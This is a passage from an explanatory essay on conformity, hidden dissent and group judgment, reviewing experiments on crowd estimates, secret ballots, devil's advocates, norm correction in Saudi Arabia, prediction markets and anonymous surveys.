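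The researcher may have started at 33% and found supporting evidence, or started at 50% and found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so an outsider who began at 33% should move only to about 35%. A friend who also began at 33%, and who remembers that the researcher did too, should move to 50%. If he remembers that she was always at 50%, he shouldn't move at all. The friend can reasonably end up with an unusual opinion without thinking he is smarter than other people.

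The essay recommends moving towards the group's view when its unusual belief owes more to research than an outsider would guess, and away from it when the belief owes less. It gives members' opinions considerably more weight than other people's on whether AI will soon cause explosive economic growth, because many members began with ordinary views and changed their minds after a lot of work. It gives their opinions only slightly more weight on whether AI will kill everyone, because many members had that worry before much research existed, and newcomers who found it absurd tended to leave. It gives their opinions less weight than other people's on whether polyamory works well, because the movement attracts unconventional personalities and has not studied relationships especially carefully.

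These weights are the economist's own impressions. The rule also depends on members remembering accurately how they formed their beliefs, and people in any movement would like to think that research persuaded them.

One reader of the essay objected that members' views deserve more weight than it allows, because members reason in similar ways and the others' conclusion is therefore a good guess at what any one of them would conclude with more time. The reader admitted that this fails if the others are deferring too.

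Another pointed to the movement's record. Its members have always been open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and some of those ideas have since come true, which seems a reason to trust the members even where their views were unusual from the start. The economist answered that outsiders can see this record too, so a member who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs some reason to think the outsiders have misjudged it. A fair record would also include the strange ideas that came to nothing, which are easier to forget.

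The same reader objected to acting on all-things-considered probabilities at all. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100, and you trust both views equally. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. If you instead calculate the plan's expected value on each view, you get $900 and $10, which average $455. The reader concluded that all-things-considered probabilities lead people to neglect bold plans.

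The economist replied that ordinary probability can deal with this if one remembers that the plan pays most in the circumstances where it is most likely to work. This seems right. The $455 figure also gives equal weight to both views, and the $275 figure is a mistake in averaging. Defying a consensus doesn't always offer a large reward, either. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a pilot who has thought of a new way to land a plane has little to gain if it works and a great deal to lose if it doesn't.

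### How well people notice that opinions aren't independent

People cannot always tell when others have copied one another or used the same evidence, so they sometimes count that evidence twice. Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, review earlier experiments with coloured balls, which gave mixed results. Participants trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard one another's guesses as when they had guessed in private. When participants were asked which kind of group was more informative, similar numbers chose each. But they were more sceptical when all the members had looked at the same ball instead of drawing one each. So people can recognise shared evidence, at least when someone points it out to them.

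Richardson and colleagues suspected that people are better at noticing social pressure. They told 246 Americans, recruited online, about a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane. One after another, all five voted for yellow. Half the participants also learned that the first speaker was very popular. Participants then rated which plane was better, from 1 (definitely blue) to 20 (definitely yellow). The average rating was 14.2 among those told nothing about the first speaker and 12.9 among those told he was popular.

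They had therefore given the consensus less weight without any direct evidence that the others were insincere. But they still leaned towards yellow, and the difference was modest, with about a 3% probability of arising by chance. Mentioning that somebody is "very popular" in such a short story also suggests that his popularity matters, whereas people may not think of it in real life.

In another version, 238 participants knew everyone's private opinion. The first speaker preferred yellow and the other four preferred blue. When the first speaker was popular, 75% of participants expected at least one of the others to vote yellow, compared with 38% when he wasn't described. In both cases, about three quarters thought all four would still privately believe in blue. Participants thus predicted preference falsification, and they themselves trusted the private majority, whatever they expected the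 team to announce.

Speaking order mattered as well as popularity. When the person who preferred yellow spoke last, hardly any participants expected him to change the others' votes. About half expected him to go along with the others if he was popular, and about 70% if he wasn't, though nearly all thought he would still prefer yellow.

These participants did better than the double-counting calculation assumes, but mostly at spotting insincerity, and Omar and Lena are sincere. Richardson and colleagues suggest that people overlook ordinary copying because they expect others to trust their own evidence over what they hear. That is often a fair assumption, since players in the urn experiments did favour the balls they had drawn themselves. It fails when everyone's own evidence is the same trial. A forum's readers can see who posted first and how much karma he has, but they can't see how many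 members read the same thing unless those members name their sources.

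## Attempts to restore dissent and what they achieved

A forum's readers can't tell which members made up their own minds, but the chair of a meeting can find out by asking everyone for an answer before anybody speaks. It is less clear whether people should then see one another's answers and revise their own, and the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict.

### Comparing estimates

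Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for coming close. On some questions they saw the others' estimates, or the average, before estimating again, and on the rest they saw neither.

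When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so the close agreement could have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of reliability.

If people's guesses converge and their average gets no worse, the individual guesses must have become more accurate on average. Suppose three people guess 100, 200 and 600 when the answer is 200. Their average is 300. If each moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 200, 250 and 450. The average is still 300, but the mean error of the individual guesses has fallen from 167 to 100, even though the person who was right is now off by 50.

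*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger test with 1,360 people recruited online. Most worked in networks of 40, estimating quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person guessed alone, then revised twice after seeing the average guess of the people they were linked to. The groups' estimates improved when everyone had the same number of links. When one central member had far more links than the rest, the estimates were as likely to get worse as better.

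The equal networks improved because people with accurate guesses revised them less. For example, Ana guesses 480 calories and Bo and Cy both guess 300, when the truth is 500. Their average is 360. If everyone moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 360. But if Ana moves only a tenth of the way while Bo and Cy still move halfway, it rises to 384.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give a general formula:

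change in the average = c × r × s

Here c measures how unevenly influence is spread, r is the correlation between people's influence and their first estimates, and s is the standard deviation of those estimates. For Ana's group, c is 0.28, r is 1 and s is 85, which gives the rise of 24 calories. The average can't change if everyone has equal influence, because c is then zero, but if one person dominates, c is large and the result depends mostly on whether she is right.

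The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Nobody dominated the Zurich groups either, and their error fell slightly. Becker and colleagues concluded that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

Whether equal influence helps a group also depends on its members' first guesses. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Equal influence worked better than concentrated influence when the guesses were spread fairly evenly around their average. Concentrated influence worked better when a few people guessed far too high, because a central member was unlikely to be one of them. A chair can get the same protection without a dominant member by taking the median guess. The Zurich students' guesses for the number of murders averaged 838, but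 their median was 170, much closer to the true number of 198.

People who want to improve their own answers have more to gain from comparing them with others'. Pilgrim and Becker pooled 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. Even when a group's average got worse, members who revised their answers after an equal exchange of numbers or an open discussion were more likely to improve than to get worse. The most accurate people usually improved too. The only exception was in groups with a dominant member, where members who revised did no better than chance when the group's average got worse.

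A committee should therefore probably collect and record separate answers before its members talk. The record matters because answers given after discussion will look more certain than they are. The procedure won't help if most members make the same mistake on their own. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a similar procedure on questions that suggest one compelling wrong answer and found that groups easily went wrong. People who had first admitted they weren't sure learned more than those who had been confidently wrong, which is a good reason to offer "not sure" as an answer.

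None of these participants had anything to fear from disagreeing. The experiments show how to limit informational influence, but they provide little evidence about people who know what they think and are afraid to say it.

### Secret ballots and speaking order

Secret ballots are meant to protect people who disagree but are afraid to say so. In June 1989 Poland's communist government held a partly free election, and voters gave the opposition movement Solidarity 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Voters also learned from the result how many others agreed with them. In East Germany, by contrast, voters who approved of the official list folded the ballot paper and dropped it in the box. Anyone who used the booth drew attention, so the booth offered little protection.

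Some evidence from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates suggests that privacy makes dissent easier but also makes it easier for members to come unprepared. In 1993 the committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the transcripts by computer and found that inexperienced members had become more conformist but also better prepared. They thought the better preparation probably mattered more.

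A ballot also shows only how many people have doubts, not why. If five members of a bridge committee vote against the official view because they know the bridge is rusting, the others won't learn about the rust from the vote.

A committee that prefers to talk can let its junior members speak first. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from about AD 200, requires this of judges in capital cases. The possible gain can be calculated for a committee whose chair is right 70% of the time and whose four junior members are each right 65% of the time, assuming that all of them reason perfectly and want only the right answer.

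| Procedure | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| The chair speaks first and the others follow her | 70% |
| The junior members speak first, in turn | 76% |
| Everyone writes down an answer before hearing the others | 78% |

Speaking in turn works slightly less well than writing because a cascade can still start among the junior members. In 2001 Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that when experts worry about their reputations, it is not always best for the least able to speak first. The order also doesn't help if everybody already knows what the chair thinks, as they did on the bridge committee.

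### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If nobody objects, a group can appoint someone to object. Asch's experiments suggest that this could work, since one ally sharply reduced conformity, and even a dissenter whose answer was further off than the majority's helped. In 1988 the psychologists Charlan Nemeth and Cynthia Chiles found that the benefit can last. Their participants first heard someone in their group repeatedly call blue slides green, which was wrong but showed them that a person can disagree. Later, in a different group, everyone else called red slides orange. Participants who had heard the earlier dissenter agreed with this second group only about 14% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who had not.

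In 2001 Nemeth and two colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who everyone knew were playing a part. Some groups didn't know what the advocate really believed, some knew that she disagreed with the case she was making, and some knew that she agreed with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three advocates. Even the advocate who believed what she was saying was less effective once she had been given the role. In a companion experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for their original view.

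One explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a risk by disagreeing, so listeners wonder what convinced her. A devil's advocate risks nothing, and the group may feel satisfied that it has heard the other side. But these experiments mainly measured how many ideas people had, and didn't show that sincere dissent led to better decisions.

Other research is more favourable to the devil's advocate. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups using one made better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the available experiments and found that having a devil's advocate was more useful than relying on an expert's plan that nobody criticised. An appointed critic thus seems better than none, but worse than a member who really disagrees.

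Red teams, which organisations set up to attack their own plans, have had less testing. The best-known example shows that a red team can't correct a plan if the organisers disregard its victories. In 2002 the American military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired general, led the enemy side. His surprise attack sank 16 American ships. The organisers put the ships back and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers had some excuse, since the exercise had other things to test and thousands of people were waiting to take part.

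### Telling people what others privately think

In pluralistic ignorance, most people in the group already dissent privately but don't realise that the others do too. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether correcting this misperception changes behaviour. Besides the national survey of Saudi men described earlier, it reports an experiment in Riyadh with 500 married men aged 18 to 35.

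The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses about how many of the others agreed, but the average guess was only 63%. A random half learned the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

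| Outcome | Men who were not told | Men who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home* | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job* | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home* | 7% | 9% |

*According to the husband, three to five months later.

About one husband in twelve signed his wife up because of the information. Sign-ups rose only among men who had underestimated the others' support, as would be expected if correcting that belief caused the increase. The difference in employment could easily be due to chance. The correction was also incomplete. Months later, the men who had been told still guessed that only 57% of their neighbours would agree, while the other men guessed 44%.

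The men might have claimed to support women working to please the researchers. To check this in the national survey, the team asked half the respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some lists included the statement about women working and others did not. The difference between the average counts showed the share of men who agreed with it, without revealing any one man's answer. Support was 80% by this method, compared with 82% when men were asked directly.

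A second experiment measured women's own choices rather than relying on husbands' reports. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping centres for 20% more pay. Telling women about the 82% before they chose raised the share who picked the shopping centres from 18% to 33%, and the share who actually turned up there from 15% to 26%.

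Agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work is a fairly weak form of support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University that largely found the same mistaken beliefs about this question, but a markedly different pattern for questions about how women's work affects the family. A hidden majority on one question may not exist on another, and where most people really do support the norm, telling them so would only strengthen it.

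### How norms unravel

Learning what others think can also free people to express views that others have good reason to dislike. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied this with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told each participant one of two facts about the 2016 presidential election, either that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area or that Hillary Clinton had won the central county. Each participant could then earn a dollar by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Half expected their choice to stay private, and the researchers let the other half think that other local participants might see it.

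| What participants learned | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump didn't change how people donated in private, but it removed their reluctance to donate in public. It raised their average estimate of the share of local voters who held an anti-immigrant view from 43% to 50%. This small change in perceived popularity was enough to change public behaviour, as in Kuran's village of East. This comparison alone can't show whether news of Trump's victory removed a stigma or news of Clinton's created one. Evidence in an earlier version of the research (2017) supports the first explanation, since the gap between public and private donations also disappeared after Trump's actual victory.

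The same news makes observers more lenient. In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked roughly 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to someone who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won, probably because that person might only have been trying to fit in. When the donation was private, the local result made no difference.

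A respectable reason for dissenting can protect the dissenter. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2022) asked American liberals whether they would post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police. All had seen an article with evidence for that position. One version of the tweet implied that they had read the article before joining a campaign against defunding, and the other that they had seen it only afterwards. People were more willing to post the first version, and those who did seemed less prejudiced to others and faced milder social penalties.

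Publishing evidence can encourage dissent even among people it doesn't persuade, because it gives them an acceptable reason to cite. But people whose real reasons are worse can cite it too. The researchers found a similar effect when conservatives had a justification for expressing anti-immigrant views.

### Rewarding accuracy and publishing null results

In urn experiments, paying players when the majority was right led them to reveal more of their evidence. Scientists have tried a related approach, betting on whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. Doubters can then earn money from their doubts without publishing them under their own names.

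In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues set up prediction markets on whether 41 psychology studies would replicate, and the markets predicted 71% of the results correctly. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects with 103 replications, about half of which succeeded. The markets were right 73% of the time. Many researchers could evidently tell which findings were doubtful, even though no one had challenged those findings in the journals.

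However, betting may have added little. A survey of the same researchers was right 71% of the time, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking people privately. A market also needs an event that will settle the bets, so it could not have resolved the β-amyloid dispute unless somebody had first agreed to run a decisive experiment.

Registered reports address the separate problem of unpublished negative results. A journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so a researcher whose findings contradict the accepted view can still publish them. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports.

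This gap is large, but it overstates the effect of the format, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies and researchers may choose the format when they expect trouble. The format does not seem to lower quality. In 2021, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers assess registered reports and comparable papers, and the registered reports scored at least slightly higher on all 19 criteria. But publication does not ensure that other researchers take notice, since the critical papers on β-amyloid were published and still went almost uncited.

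### The costs of more dissent

Most objections are wrong, and it takes time to find out which. If a nine-member committee spends two hours on each objection and one in twenty is right, it uses 360 person-hours for every mistake it catches. That may be worthwhile when designing a bridge, but not when choosing the colour of its railings. Disagreement can also make a group less pleasant. In Schweiger's experiment, the groups told to reach a consensus made worse recommendations, but their members were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to work together again.

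A group that welcomes doubt also gives an opening to people who want to delay a decision. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The industry paid for research and publicity that made the evidence against smoking look less settled than it was.

Such a campaign can rely entirely on honest research. If 100 small studies each have a 70% chance of detecting a real danger, about 30 will miss it, and a company can publicise those 30. Weatherall, O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this strategy and found that it could keep policymakers misinformed even while scientists reached the right answer.

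A full list of the studies is a better defence than a ban on dissent because it includes the other 70 studies. It also helps to know who paid for an objection. Anonymity best protects frightened employees, but it also helps paid lobbyists by hiding who paid them.

### When dissenters can still be identified and punished

Several of these remedies depend on nobody retaliating. Written estimates offer little protection if people have to sign them, and asking junior members to speak first exposes those with the most to lose. Encouraging sincere dissent also leaves dissenters open to retaliation. A devil's advocate is safer because she can say she was only doing her job, but people take her less seriously for the same reason.

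Correcting people's beliefs about what others think helps when those others impose the penalty for dissent. In the earlier village example, where each additional dissenter took 1 off a penalty of 10, a woman whose discomfort at pretending is 6.5 will speak if she expects four others to join her, so an opinion survey might persuade her to speak. If the penalty comes from an employer who can dismiss every dissenter, it stays at 10 and she keeps quiet whatever the survey finds. The survey may also do harm if people don't believe it is anonymous, because their false answers will then look like proof that everyone agrees.

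Secret ballots and anonymous markets can still work under these conditions if they are truly secret. Surveys can too if they hide each person's true answer even from the people running them. For example, a company can ask its employees whether they have seen a safety fault and have each one toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person has seen a fault, but the total still shows roughly how many people have. If 650 of 1,000 employees say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 150 came from the 500 or so who told the truth, so about 30% of the staff have seen a fault.

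This method wouldn't work for a nine-member committee, because chance would have too much effect on the result. It also collects only yes-or-no answers, but correcting an error often requires details, which can identify the person who gives them. If only one member has been under the bridge, the others can tell that she wrote the anonymous note about the rust.
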